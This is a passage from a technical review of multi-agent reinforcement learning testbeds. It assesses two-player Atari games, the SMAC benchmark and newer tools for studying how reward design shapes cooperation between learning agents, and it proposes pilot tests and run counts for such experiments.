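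They tried the same in *Pong* and gave up. The punishment only works on a learner that gives enough weight to later rewards, and A3C was unstable with such settings. Their experiments normally used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and their agents acted on every eighth frame, or 7.5 times per second. A loss that arrives 20 seconds after an attack is 150 steps away and counts for only 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%, of its full value. Raising γ increases that weight, but it also makes the learner's estimates depend on events much further ahead.

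Limited memory is another obstacle. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that agents that see only the current screen cannot reward past cooperation, because the screen does not show how the partner behaved earlier. The Tartu agents saw four frames at a time, so they had nearly the same limitation, apart from anything they could infer from the displayed score. Their competition at ρ = 0.5 is therefore weak evidence about whether agents with a memory would cooperate there. Memory may not be enough, however. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained simple agents that could remember the previous round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. These agents reliably learned to cooperate only when the payoffs made cooperation the better choice in every round, so the game was no longer a dilemma.

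### Was *Pong* a good choice?

Pong was a good test game for the question the Tartu group asked. Changing one number in the reward, ρ, turned attacking play into straight passing, and a second team found the same contrast with a different algorithm. I would place much less weight on the exact shape of the transition, because it rests on one or two trained pairs per value of ρ.

The game's main weakness was the serve. Agents could avoid every penalty by not serving, so the measures did not distinguish keeping a rally going from not serving, and some pairs got more practice than others. Automatic serving would have fixed both problems. A deeper limitation is that cooperation in *Pong* takes only one simple form. Both players do the same thing, neither has to give anything up for the other at ρ = −1, and they have no tasks to divide.

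The three criteria leave out how soon the consequences of an action reach the player, and the failed retraining suggests that this matters. In *Coins*, a partner can retaliate within a few moves by taking a coin of the other player's colour, whereas in *Pong* the partner has to win a rally first.

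## How the two-player Atari games measure up

Another two-player Atari game might avoid *Pong*'s trouble with the serve and allow more varied cooperation. The multiplayer extension of the ALE that Black and colleagues released in 2020 offers 18 games.

### The collection

Black and colleagues count 24 games on the 18 cartridges because they treat very different modes of a cartridge as separate games. *Video Olympics* contains *Pong*, *Quadrapong*, *Foozpong*, volleyball and basketball. *Combat* has tanks and planes, and *Entombed* has a competitive and a cooperative mode.

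To keep their preferences out of the collection, they tried to include every multiplayer game the ALE already supported. They extended 14 of the 19 and explained four of the omissions. In *Freeway* and *Blackjack*, the players do not affect each other. In *Hangman*, one player can always win. *Lost Luggage* gives its two players different roles, which would have taken more work than the project allowed. They then added four new cartridges, choosing *Combat*, *Joust* and *Warlords* for their fame and *Maze Craze* for the unusual planning it requires. Of these four, only *Joust* has a single-player mode.

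This is a sensible way to build a broad benchmark, but it gives little guidance on which games suit an experiment on incentives. The table applies the three criteria to eleven games from the collection and to *Breakout*. The percentages are DQN's human-normalised scores. "No early score" means the game has a single-player mode but was not among the 49 on which DeepMind tested DQN.

| Game | Simultaneous play | Single-player competence | Competitive structure | Ease of switching rewards |
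|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | Yes | Yes (132%) | Zero-sum, apart from any late-serve penalty | Easy, and avoiding lost points takes skill |
| *Tennis* | Yes | Yes (143%) | Zero-sum | Easy, apart from the stalling penalty |
| *Boxing* | Yes | Yes (1,708%) | Zero-sum | Easy to code, but agents can just stay apart |
| *Ice Hockey* | Yes | Not quite (79%) | Zero-sum | Easy to code, but agents can just not shoot |
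| *Space Invaders* | Yes, in some modes | Yes (121%) | Mixed-motive | Easy, but may change behaviour little |
| *Joust* | Yes | No early score | Mixed-motive | Harder: the program must identify who was hit |
| *Wizard of Wor* | Yes | No (67%) | Mixed-motive | Harder, for the same reason |
| *Entombed* | Yes | No early score | Zero-sum or common-payoff, depending on the mode | Built in, but the modes reward different events |
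| *Warlords* | Yes, with four players | No single-player mode | One winner, with room for alliances | Moderate: the researcher must define teams |
| *Combat* | Yes | No single-player mode | Zero-sum | Easy to code, but agents can just hold fire |
| *Othello* | No | No early score | Zero-sum | Poor: almost every game has one loser |
| *Breakout* | No | Yes | None, as the players do not interact | No useful effect |

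*Tennis* is the closest substitute for *Pong*. But DQN's human-normalized score of 143% overstates how well it played, because both the agent and the human in that comparison lost on average.

### When a new reward makes a poor game

*Boxing* looks excellent on the first two criteria. According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.atari.boxing.boxing*, a long jab scores 1 point, a close power punch 2 and a knockout 100, and the opponent loses whatever the scorer gains. A few lines of code could make both players lose points for every punch. They would then do best by standing apart for the two minutes of the match, which an agent can do by taking no action.

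*Ice Hockey* and *Combat* have much the same problem, since two agents can avoid most goals or hits by not shooting. In *Pong* and *Tennis*, a ball in play goes out unless someone returns it, so cooperation requires skill except at the serve. This is why the serve caused so much trouble in *Pong*.

A shared penalty can affect behaviour only if the players can change how often they incur it. Almost every completed game of *Othello* has exactly one loser, so if both players get −1 whenever either loses, they will get −1 however they play, unless they draw. Races such as *Maze Craze* have the same flaw.

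Switching a game's rewards from competitive to cooperative can also leave the best behaviour almost unchanged, as in *Space Invaders*. Each player normally scores for shooting invaders and when the invaders hit the other player. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley made the game cooperative in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021). They removed the bonus for the other player being hit and gave both players the sum of their rewards. They trained several algorithms with five random seeds each, using the console's memory as input instead of the screen.

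DQN performed well, and did no worse with the shared reward than with separate ones. Lee and colleagues point out that the two ships can pass through each other, so the players don't need to coordinate their movements. Each can help the team by shooting as many invaders as possible, which also maximises its own score. A high team score in this game is therefore poor evidence of cooperation.

The bonus does create some conflict in the original game, but perhaps not much. The players share three lives, so when one is hit, the other gains the bonus but loses some of the time left to score. The hit benefits that player only if the bonus is worth more than the points they would have earned with the lost life. The players also have few ways to cause such a hit, because they cannot shoot each other.

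A researcher could get a stronger contrast by rewarding each player with its own points minus the other's. This makes the game zero-sum, and neither player can shoot an invader that the other has already shot. The agents might then compete for the most valuable targets, whereas agents with a summed reward would get the same reward whichever of them shot a target.

### *Entombed*: helping and hindering with the same tool

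In *Entombed*, both players move through a scrolling maze where they can collect power-ups and use them to clear obstacles for each other or block each other's way. Unlike *Pong*, the game therefore has identifiable acts of help and harm. Because the maze scrolls, agents also cannot protect themselves by refusing to play.

The two modes seem to provide a ready-made way to switch between competitive and cooperative rewards. In the competitive mode, when one player loses a life, that player is penalised and the other gains. In the cooperative mode, both players score for each section of the maze they pass, with the unfortunate side effect, described earlier, that they also score after a death.

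However, comparing the two modes would not isolate the effect of common interest. One mode rewards deaths, while the cooperative mode rewards progress, which happens at different times and probably more often. If agents played better in the cooperative mode, the cause might be more frequent feedback rather than their common interest.

Staying in the competitive mode and applying the *Pong* scheme to lost lives would be better. The player who loses a life always gets −1, and the other gets ρ. At ρ = 1 the game is zero-sum. At ρ = −1 both players get −1 whenever either dies, so each has a reason to clear a path for the other. This version never rewards a player for dying, and lost lives determine the rewards at every value of ρ.

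If both players lost a life in the same step, their original gains and penalties would cancel out, and a wrapper that read only the rewards would miss both deaths. The multiplayer interface also reports each player's remaining lives, so the wrapper can count deaths directly.

The main doubt about *Entombed* is whether agents can learn to play it well. DeepMind's 2015 tests did not include it, and mazes were hard for DQN. The main ALE has included the game since version 0.7.0, released in 2021, so a researcher can now train a single agent on it before starting the two-player experiment.

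### *Warlords*: alliances without agreements

Tampuu and colleagues named *Warlords* as a game for testing whether players cooperate against an adversary. Each of four players guards a fortress in one corner, deflects a ball away from it and tries to send the ball into the others' walls. According to the Farama Foundation, a player gets −1 when its fortress falls, and the last player standing gets +1.

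These rewards add up to −2 in every completed game, so the players as a group cannot gain or lose by playing differently. Two of them can still gain at the expense of the others. A player who wins with probability *p* expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

Four equally skilled players each win a quarter of the time, for an expected reward of −0.5. If two of them always eliminate the other two before fighting each other, each ally wins half the time and has an expected reward of 0. An alliance can therefore raise each ally's expected reward by 0.5, but only one ally can win, so they must eventually fight each other.

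Black and colleagues suggest that players might coordinate attacks on whoever is strongest or best placed. Simple agents could plausibly learn this, because the screen shows the state of the walls. Alliances based on past favours would be harder to learn, since an agent that sees only four frames cannot remember who attacked it a minute ago.

Joint attacks would not prove that the agents had formed an alliance. Three agents might each attack the strongest player because it is the greatest threat to them, regardless of what the others do. One way to check is to replace one of the attackers with an agent that never attacks the strongest player. If the others then stop attacking that player, they were probably depending on the replaced agent's help.

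*Warlords* has no single-player mode, so researchers have to measure skill against scripted or held-out opponents. Each agent also faces three opponents whose behavior changes as they learn, whereas in *Pong* it faces only one.

### *Outlaw*, and *Combat* as a stand-in

The other game Tampuu and colleagues recommended was *Outlaw*, a simple shooting game. They thought a restricted mode could serve as a real-time approximation of the prisoner's dilemma, but they did not specify the payoffs. *Outlaw* is not among the 24 games or on the list of multi-agent games in the Farama Foundation's *ALE Documentation*. A researcher who wanted to use it would have to write the code that reads both players' scores and detects the end of a game.

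A shooting game needs the right rewards to become a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a player gets ρ for hitting the other and −1 for being hit. A player who shoots at someone who holds fire lands *h* hits, and if both shoot, each lands *k* hits. The rewards are:

| | Other holds fire | Other shoots |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds fire | 0 | −*h* |
| Player shoots | ρ*h* | −(1 − ρ)*k* |

With *h* = *k* = 10 and ρ = 0.5, a player who holds fire gets 0 if the other player also holds fire and −10 if the other shoots. A player who shoots gets 5 or −5 in the same two cases. Shooting is better whatever the other player does, yet both would do better if neither shot. At ρ = 1, which is ordinary zero-sum scoring, the duel is not a prisoner's dilemma, because two shooters average 0, the same as two players who hold fire.

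*Combat* is already in the collection and can use the same rewards. In its tank modes, players steer around a field, with or without obstacles, and shoot at each other. The plane modes are less suitable because players cannot control their speed, which makes it harder to avoid each other.

Such a game is better than *Pong* for studying reciprocity because a shot is easy to recognise as an attack, and the victim can shoot back within seconds. In *Pong*, Lerer and Peysakhovich needed simulations to decide whether a player had defected, and the punishment arrived too late for their learning agents. However, holding fire takes no skill, which is a weakness if the question is whether agents can learn to coordinate.

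### Self-play results

Black and colleagues trained agents on every game in the collection using Ape-X DQN. One network played all sides, and an extra input channel identified which player the network was controlling. The agents saw small greyscale images and acted on every fourth frame. To make memorised sequences less useful, the software repeated the previous action 25% of the time instead of carrying out the new one.

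As training progressed, the researchers matched the agent against a player that chose its actions at random and compared the agent's reward with the average for two random players. The agent had not trained against a random player, so this tested whether its skills carried over to an unfamiliar, though very weak, opponent.

*Boxing* was among the successes. The agent learned to back away from punches and to push its opponent against the wall, where the opponent could not dodge as easily. In *Tennis*, the agent moved to the right place to receive a basic serve and then stayed there. This strategy did well against a random player but would presumably fail against anyone who could aim their shots.

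The agents for *Joust* and *Wizard of Wor* did worse than random players, which Black and colleagues blamed on mixed motives. They also classed *Space Invaders* and *Mario Bros* as mixed-motive games but reported no such failure in them. A possible reason is that players of *Joust* and *Wizard of Wor* can score by attacking each other directly. In the Farama Foundation's version of *Wizard of Wor*, a player scores 1,000 points for hitting the other player and between 200 and 2,500 for a monster.

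The training setup suggests two other explanations:

- Reward clipping. In training, a 200-point monster, a 2,500-point monster and the other player all counted as 1 point. The agents learned to collect as many hits as possible, but their evaluation used the full scores.
- Flickering. Black and colleagues do not list combining consecutive frames, the usual remedy for flickering objects, among their preprocessing steps. If they left it out, the *Joust* agents might never have seen one of the knights.

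An agent that cannot see its enemies can easily do worse than a random player, for instance by standing still. Flickering is a less convincing explanation for *Wizard of Wor*, because its objects always appear in at least one of the agent's last four images.

A researcher could test the mixed-motive explanation by removing the reward for hitting the other player and training again. To identify that reward, the program would have to check whether the other player lost a life in the same step, because a 1,000-point reward might also come from a monster. If the agents still did worse than random, the conflict between them would not be the main cause.

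Black and colleagues expected these games to need league training, in which agents practise against a varied population of past and specialised opponents. DeepMind had used this method for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The team's difficulties may have been partly practical. One of the developers recalls on a project page, *Multi-Agent Arcade Learning Environment*, that the training software, RLlib, was needlessly complicated and that the team later moved to a simpler library. The baselines show that agents can learn a game to some level, as in *Boxing*, but the failures are weak evidence about mixed motives.

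### A later tournament in *Pong*

Lee and colleagues also trained several algorithms on two-player *Pong*, then matched them against each other, swapping sides halfway. DRON, a relative of DQN that learns a model of its opponent, won most often, and ordinary DQN came a close second. Only these two won more than half their games.

Because the gap was small, Lee and colleagues suggested that a *Pong* agent can play much the same way whatever its opponent does, as long as it follows the ball. If so, *Pong* is a poor choice for testing whether agents can model each other. However, the matches were short, with a limit of 200 steps, and nobody tuned the algorithms for the game. In addition, He and colleagues found that some opponents could beat a standard DQN agent almost every time, which suggests that the opponent's style matters.

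The right-hand player always served first in this tournament, and whoever won a point served next. Lee and colleagues considered this a clear advantage. Any comparison of two *Pong* agents should therefore have each agent play half its games on each side.

### Limits of the catalogue

All these games show every player the same picture. This keeps experiments simple, but researchers cannot give one agent information that another lacks, so they cannot easily use the games to test trust, deception or knowledge sharing.

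A few modes hide information from both players. *Maze Craze* can conceal part of the maze, and *Combat* can make the tanks invisible except when they fire or run into an obstacle. An agent might still track its own invisible tank by remembering its moves, but it would need to remember more than four frames. The console's memory is a poor choice of input in these modes, because it has to contain the positions of the hidden tanks.

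Most of the games are for two players, while *Warlords* and some *Video Olympics* games allow four. Researchers therefore can't use them to study how cooperation changes with group size, except from two players to four.

The games also have no communication channel. Agents can signal only through their actions in the game, and it is hard to tell a signal from an ordinary move. Lee and colleagues tested communication in a different PettingZoo game, *Simple Reference*, in which each agent knows only the other's destination and has to communicate it.

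Most players also have identical abilities, partly because Black and colleagues left out *Lost Luggage*. Games 97–112 on the *Space Invaders* cartridge are a good example of dividing a task, since one player moves the cannon and the other fires it. But Black and colleagues document only modes 33 to 64 of that cartridge, so a researcher would have to check whether the software can load Games 97–112 and assign their rewards correctly.

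### The tools in 2026

The multiplayer games still work with current software. The Farama Foundation's *The Multi-Agent Arcade Learning Environment* describes the package as a fork, or separate branch, of the ALE. Version 0.1.12 has ready-made builds for Python up to 3.14. Most researchers will find it easier to use the games through PettingZoo, which offers colour images, greyscale images or the console's memory as observations.

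The main ALE has developed separately. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) describe a fast built-in system for running many copies of a game at once, which gained support for graphics processors (GPUs) in version 0.12.0 in May 2026. But the main interface accepts only one player's action at a time, so installing the newer package will not speed up a two-player experiment.

*JAXtari* is faster still. Delfosse and colleagues rewrote 45 Atari games in JAX, a library for running numerical code on GPUs. Training a PPO agent for 100 million steps on one GPU took an average of 32 minutes with screen images as input and 8 minutes with object positions. The nine *Pong* runs of 2015 totaled 112.5 million steps, which would take about 36 minutes at the slower rate, although that rate is for single-agent training with a different algorithm.

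The games are also easy to change because their rules are in readable Python code. A researcher can alter a rule before the program compiles the game or adjust the state and reward after each step. Ready-made changes to *Pong* include an opponent that moves at random and an extra reward for speeding up the ball. A reward switch like the Tartu group's would take only a few more lines of code if the game had two learning players.

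JAXAtari does not support two-player play, at least in its published interface. According to JAXAtari's *Base Environment*, each step takes one action and returns one reward. JAXAtari's *Pong Environment* calls the two paddles "player" and "enemy", and the computer controls the enemy. *JAXtari* also leaves out the original cartridges' game modes, so there is no two-player mode to select. Of the twelve games in the table, it includes only *Pong*, *Tennis*, *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*.

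A programmer could add a second player to *Pong* by replacing the code that moves the enemy paddle with code that follows another agent's actions. The game's state already records both scores, so the program could calculate a reward for each side. This would be a new game, and the researcher would have to compare it with the original two-player mode, including the rules for serving. Delfosse and colleagues checked only single-player games.

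For a small study with a few training runs, the existing multiplayer package is the safer choice. The extra programming is more likely to be worthwhile in a study that repeats training many times at each value of ρ, which was not feasible in the 2015 experiment. Until that programming is done, *JAXtari* is useful for finding out how quickly a single agent learns *Pong* or *Tennis* and which shortcuts it learns.

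## Pilot tests before committing to a game

A game can meet all three criteria and still let agents score well without responding to each other. Researchers can't detect this from the score. Similarly, in *Pong*, researchers had to hide the opponent's paddle to discover that some agents relied on it. A researcher can check for the problem with six pilot tests, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

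| Pilot test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Random player against random player | One side wins more often, or rewards almost never arrive |
| Open-loop policy, which acts on the time step alone | It does nearly as well as an agent that sees the game |
| Policy without memory | It matches an agent with memory, in a study that is about memory |
| Replaced or frozen partner | The score collapses with an equally skilled stranger, or stays the same with an idle partner |
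| Both reward extremes | The agents play alike under both |
| Repeated training runs | Pairs with the same rewards differ as much as pairs with different rewards |

### Random against random

Testing a game with random players takes minutes because they need no training. If the game treats both sides equally, each should win about half the matches, usually between 86 and 114 out of 200 if there are no draws. A result outside that range suggests that one side has an advantage, such as always serving first, or that the program assigns rewards to the wrong player.

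The researcher can use the same matches to check the reward switch. In *Pong*, two random players should average −0.25 per point at ρ = 0.5 and each get exactly −1 per point at ρ = −1. Any other result means the reward code has an error or the game has a reward the researcher did not know about.

The researcher should also count how often random players receive a reward, because learning agents start by acting almost at random and cannot learn from a reward they never reach. Rewards are frequent in *Pong* because every missed ball produces one, but they may be too rare in a game that rewards only joint success. If two agents each have an independent 1% chance of doing their part in an episode, both will succeed in only one episode in 10,000 on average.

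### Open-loop policies and Atari's determinism

An open-loop policy is a fixed list of actions, one for each step. In a deterministic game that always starts the same way, some open-loop policy can achieve the best possible score.

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested an algorithm that exploits this, called the Brute. It records everything it has tried, replays the best sequence of actions so far and occasionally takes a random action in search of a better one. The Brute beat DQN in two of five games.

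They then introduced sticky actions. If the agent chooses action *a*, the console carries out

- *a* with probability 1 − ς
- the previous action again with probability ς.

They recommend ς = 0.25, the value that Black and colleagues later used in their self-play training. These are average scores after 50 million frames, for three of the five games:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
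|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |

Sticky actions ruined the Brute but barely affected DQN. In *Space Invaders*, the Brute's 148 points are no better than a random player's score.

The disturbance is small for an agent that watches the screen. The console makes a new random draw on every frame until the new action takes effect, so the average delay is ς/(1 − ς), or a third of a frame when ς = 0.25. With a frame skip of four, only 0.4% of decisions (0.25⁴) never take effect. But these delays soon put a memorised sequence of actions out of step with the game.

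Other remedies work less well than sticky actions. Starting each game with a random number of idle steps leaves everything after the start deterministic, and Machado and colleagues point out that it has no effect in *Freeway*. Replacing some actions with random ones can be too harsh. In *Q\*bert*, one wrong jump sends the player off a pyramid, whereas an agent with sticky actions can usually cancel a move in time.

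In two-player experiments, sticky actions also make repeated test matches differ. Two trained agents that never explore will play the same match every time from the same start, so ten test matches would give no more information than one. The Tartu group avoided this by keeping 1% of actions random during testing.

Even with sticky actions, agents may not have to respond to each other. When two cooperative *Pong* agents pass the ball straight along the top edge, two policies that always press "up" could probably keep the rally going. Sticky actions would not disrupt them, because the repeated action is also "up". A researcher should therefore test open-loop policies under the cooperative reward too, with sticky actions on.

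### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

The best-known failure of this test involved the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles from the strategy game *StarCraft II*. According to *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), each learning agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in scripts control the enemy army. The measure of success is the win rate, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat.

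SMAC became a standard benchmark, and by 2022 the best methods won almost every battle in most of its 14 scenarios. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that saw only the time step and their own identity number, and compared their win rates with those of agents that had the usual view of the battle. They used two common algorithms, MAPPO (a multi-agent version of PPO) and QMIX (which extends DQN to teams).

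| Result without observations | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| MAPPO's win rate was indistinguishable from the normal one | bane_vs_bane, 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z |
| MAPPO's win rate was high, but well below normal | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| MAPPO learned nothing, but QMIX did well | 2c_vs_64zg |
| Neither algorithm found a good policy | 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor |

The names describe the armies, so 8m_vs_9m is eight marines against nine. The four scenarios in the last row were the only ones where both algorithms failed. In many of the others, a team could win by repeating a memorized sequence of actions, even though its play looked like teamwork, with several units attacking the same enemy.

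These agents also received a list of available actions at each step, which may have revealed something about the battle. But a second experiment supported the same conclusion. The researchers trained a network to predict QMIX's value estimates with every feature of the battle hidden. For most of an episode, its typical error was only 5–10% of the average value.

Their new version, SMACv2, randomly chooses the units and starting positions for each battle and varies range by unit type. Open-loop agents could not learn a good policy in any of its scenarios. With normal observations, MAPPO and QMIX had roughly even win rates when the armies were the same size and very low ones when 20 units faced 23. When Ellis and colleagues removed the random starting positions, MAPPO's win rate rose to nearly 100%, so they account for much of the added difficulty.

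*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) goes further with MessySMAC, which varies the starts and also adds noise to the agents' observations. An Atari researcher can get some of the same variety by saving the emulator's state at many points in earlier matches and starting new matches from those states.

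### A policy without memory

The next test compares a feed-forward network with a recurrent network trained in the same way. The feed-forward network acts only on what it currently observes, while the recurrent network also carries a summary of the past from step to step. If both do equally well, the agents probably do not need memory. The game is then suitable for studying how agents hit a ball back and forth, but not whether they return favours.

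Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues ran this comparison on 37 cooperative scenarios in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026). They trained each kind of network with MAPPO and with IPPO, in which every agent learns alone. Memory gave a statistically significant advantage in only 16 scenarios (43%).

They also measured how agents used information about each other. The table gives the number of scenarios that passed each check:

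| Scenarios | Memory improves the score | Teammate's information helps predict actions | Actions coordinated within a step | Actions coordinated over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle games (MPE) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original SMAC maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
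| *Hanabi* | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| *Overcooked*, version 1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| *Overcooked*, version 2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

SMAX is a faster imitation of SMAC. In MaBrax, several agents each control part of a robot's body. *Hanabi* is a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, and *Overcooked* is a game about sharing a kitchen. The particle games, in which dots move around a plane, look the simplest, but they were the only group to pass every check. In one of them, a speaker that cannot move knows the goal and must guide a listener to it through a narrow message channel. A simple game can therefore require more coordination than an elaborate one if its agents have different information.

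The memory results for SMAX seem to contradict the success of open-loop policies on the original SMAC maps. One possible explanation is that a recurrent network, unlike a feed-forward one, can count steps, which is all it needs to follow a fixed sequence of actions. Giving the feed-forward network the time step as an input would show whether memory does more than count steps.

### Two measures from the audit

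The first measure, history–action relevance, indicates how much an agent's memory influences its actions. Let *A* be the action, *O* the current observation and *M* the memory. H(*A* | *O*) is the entropy of the action, or how uncertain an observer who knows *O* would be about it. The measure is the share of this uncertainty that disappears when the observer also learns *M*:

relevance = [H(*A* | *O*) − H(*A* | *O*, *M*)] / H(*A* | *O*).

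If a paddle goes up half the time and down half the time when facing the same screen, its choice has one bit of uncertainty. If its memory determines the choice, the measure is 1. If memory only changes the odds to 75:25, the remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits and the measure is 0.19.

All 37 scenarios produced policies that used history in this sense, but memory improved the score in only 16, so an agent's actions can depend on its past in ways that do not help it.

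The second measure, directed action information, concerns the influence of one agent on another over time. It is the share of the uncertainty about agent *j*'s next action that disappears when the observer adds agent *i*'s past to *j*'s own past:

influence of *i* on *j* = Σₜ [H(*A*ⱼ,ₜ | past of *j*) − H(*A*ⱼ,ₜ | past of *j*, past of *i*)] / Σₜ H(*A*ⱼ,ₜ | past of *j*).

The sums run over the time steps of an episode, and each "past" includes what the agent saw and did before step *t*. The measure is zero if *i*'s past adds nothing to the prediction.

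This measure suits games in which each player sees something different. In *Pong*, both players see the whole screen, so one player's past already contains most of what the other has done. The result could be close to zero even if each player responds to every shot. A more direct test for Atari games is to change one player's action in a replay and watch how the other responds.

Estimates of these measures can be above zero by chance. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within an episode, recalculated the measures and counted a scenario as passing if the real value exceeded the average shuffled one. This standard is lenient because a measure that picked up only noise would pass about half the time. Only one of the training methods had to meet it for a scenario to pass. For both reasons, the last three columns of the table probably overstate how common coordination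 is. The memory column is more reliable because it also requires a significant difference in score.

### A replaced or frozen partner

Agents that train together can get high scores from shared habits alone. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict the others' choices. All four share a reward for correct predictions.

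Agents that could see their neighbours' previous actions scored 9.6 without memory and 10.0 with it. Agents that saw nothing, not even the time step, still scored 8.9 to 9.2. The agents had settled on predictable actions, so they didn't need to see each other's. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with fixed-policy agents, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8 for every type of agent, including those that could see their neighbours' actions.

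A lower score could just mean that the replacements were bad partners. To test whether agents could learn to work with such partners, the researchers trained new agents from scratch alongside two that repeated fixed cycles of actions, starting at a random point in each episode. Agents with memory learned to predict the cycles, those without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The learning method could therefore produce agents that respond to their partners, but the original game had not required them to.

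For a two-player game, it is worth trying two replacements:

- An idle or random partner. If the remaining agent's score hardly changes, its partner did not matter.
- A skilled partner from another training run with the same rewards. If a cooperative pair's score collapses, the original partners were relying on a private habit.

In a competitive game, He and colleagues' method of training an opponent against a frozen agent is also a useful pilot test. If the opponent does not start to win more often, either the frozen agent is very good or the players have little influence over each other.

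### Both reward extremes

Before training agents at nine values of ρ, a researcher should first train them at +1 and −1. If agents play alike at both ends, intermediate values are unlikely to be worth the computing time. Scoring each pair under the other pair's rewards also helps. If the competitive agents earn as much cooperative reward as the agents trained for it, changing the reward has not produced any useful cooperation.

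The pilot is also the time to choose measures of behaviour, since rally length alone could not distinguish ρ = 0.5 from ρ = −0.5 in the Tartu experiments. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) recommend measuring total reward alongside how much agents get in each other's way, whether they complete joint tasks, how they divide the work, and how much effort they waste.

In the main test game, agents choose tasks at different locations. If several choose the same task, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a turn. The number of conflicts at a decision point is the number of tasks that more than one agent chose. If six agents choose tasks A, A, A, B, B and C, there are two conflicts, three agents lose a turn and three different tasks get done. Counting only the conflicts would hide the fact that two agents lost a turn over task A but only one over task B.

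Cardei and colleagues found that teams with nearly identical rewards could differ substantially on such measures. They also warn that agents may avoid conflict by doing nothing, as the *Pong* agents did when they did not serve. It helps to report the number of conflicts per opportunity for conflict, along with how much the agents accomplished.

At the cooperative extreme, a researcher can also search for situations in which coordination breaks down. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as one that comes from incompatible choices, even though each agent does what it considers best. Their method compares the agents' highest Q-values at the start of an episode and selects that start for testing if

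|max Q₁ − max Q₂| > threshold.

Agents that share a reward should have similar estimates of the total reward. If one estimates 100 and the other 20, at least one of them is wrong. In most of the configurations tested across four environments, choosing starting states where the agents' estimates disagreed exposed more failures than random selection or a genetic search did. However, any episode with an unusually low reward counted as a failure, so some of these failures may have been one agent's mistake.

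This method would suit *Pong* at ρ = −1, where two separate DQNs see the same screen and receive the same reward. The Tartu group already recorded Q-values for 500 saved situations, so the comparison would take almost no extra work. It would not work at other values of ρ, where accurate networks can predict different rewards for the two players. Agreement would not prove coordination, because both networks may overestimate the reward.

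### How many training runs?

Extra test matches cannot make up for training only one pair, which was a weakness of the *Pong* results. *TANDEM* (2026), a study of cooperative learning methods, acknowledges the same weakness in its own results. It trained one policy per method and tested each in 100 new episodes, so it presents its comparisons as conditional on a single random draw in training.

The 2026 audit trained each configuration ten times and tested it over 32 episodes after every 5% of training, citing an evaluation protocol for cooperative learning by Gorsane and colleagues (2022). *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recommends at least five runs for its single-agent tasks.

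Five runs is also the smallest number that can support a claim under the audit's statistical test, which compares matched runs. If two reward settings had the same effect, each matched pair of runs would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance that all five pairs favour the predicted setting would then be 1/2⁵, or 3.1%, which is below the usual 5% limit. With four runs it would be 6.3%, so even a unanimous result is not significant. With ten runs, the result can be significant even if a few pairs favour the other setting.

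The number also depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, each setting needs roughly

*n* = 16 × (σ/δ)²

runs, where δ is the difference and σ is the standard deviation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives figures that fit this formula: about 9 runs to detect a difference of 2 percentage points and 36 to detect 1 point. Those are repeated evaluations of AI agents, not training runs, but the arithmetic is the same. If the standard deviation between *Pong* pairs with the same rewards were 1.5 hits per rally, confirming the drop of 2.4 hits between ρ = 0.5 and 0.25 would take about six pairs at each value.

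Averaging across runs can hide the most interesting result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging. This keeps a few outliers from distorting a comparison of algorithms. But if two of eight pairs never learn to cooperate, it may discard those two. A study of emergent behaviour should show every run and report how many pairs cooperated.

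Finding even one such exception takes several runs. If one pair in five fails to cooperate, a single run has an 80% chance of missing this, five runs have a 33% chance, and ten have an 11% chance. Training ten *Pong* pairs at each of nine values of ρ would take 1.1 billion steps. Training ten pairs at each of only the lowest and highest values would take 250 million, so this is a sensible first stage.

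### Do the tests describe the game or the agents?

These diagnostics describe trained policies, which depend on the algorithm as well as the game, so a stronger or weaker algorithm might give different results for the same scenario. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they study trained policies deliberately because they want to know what behaviour the games produce in widely used algorithms.

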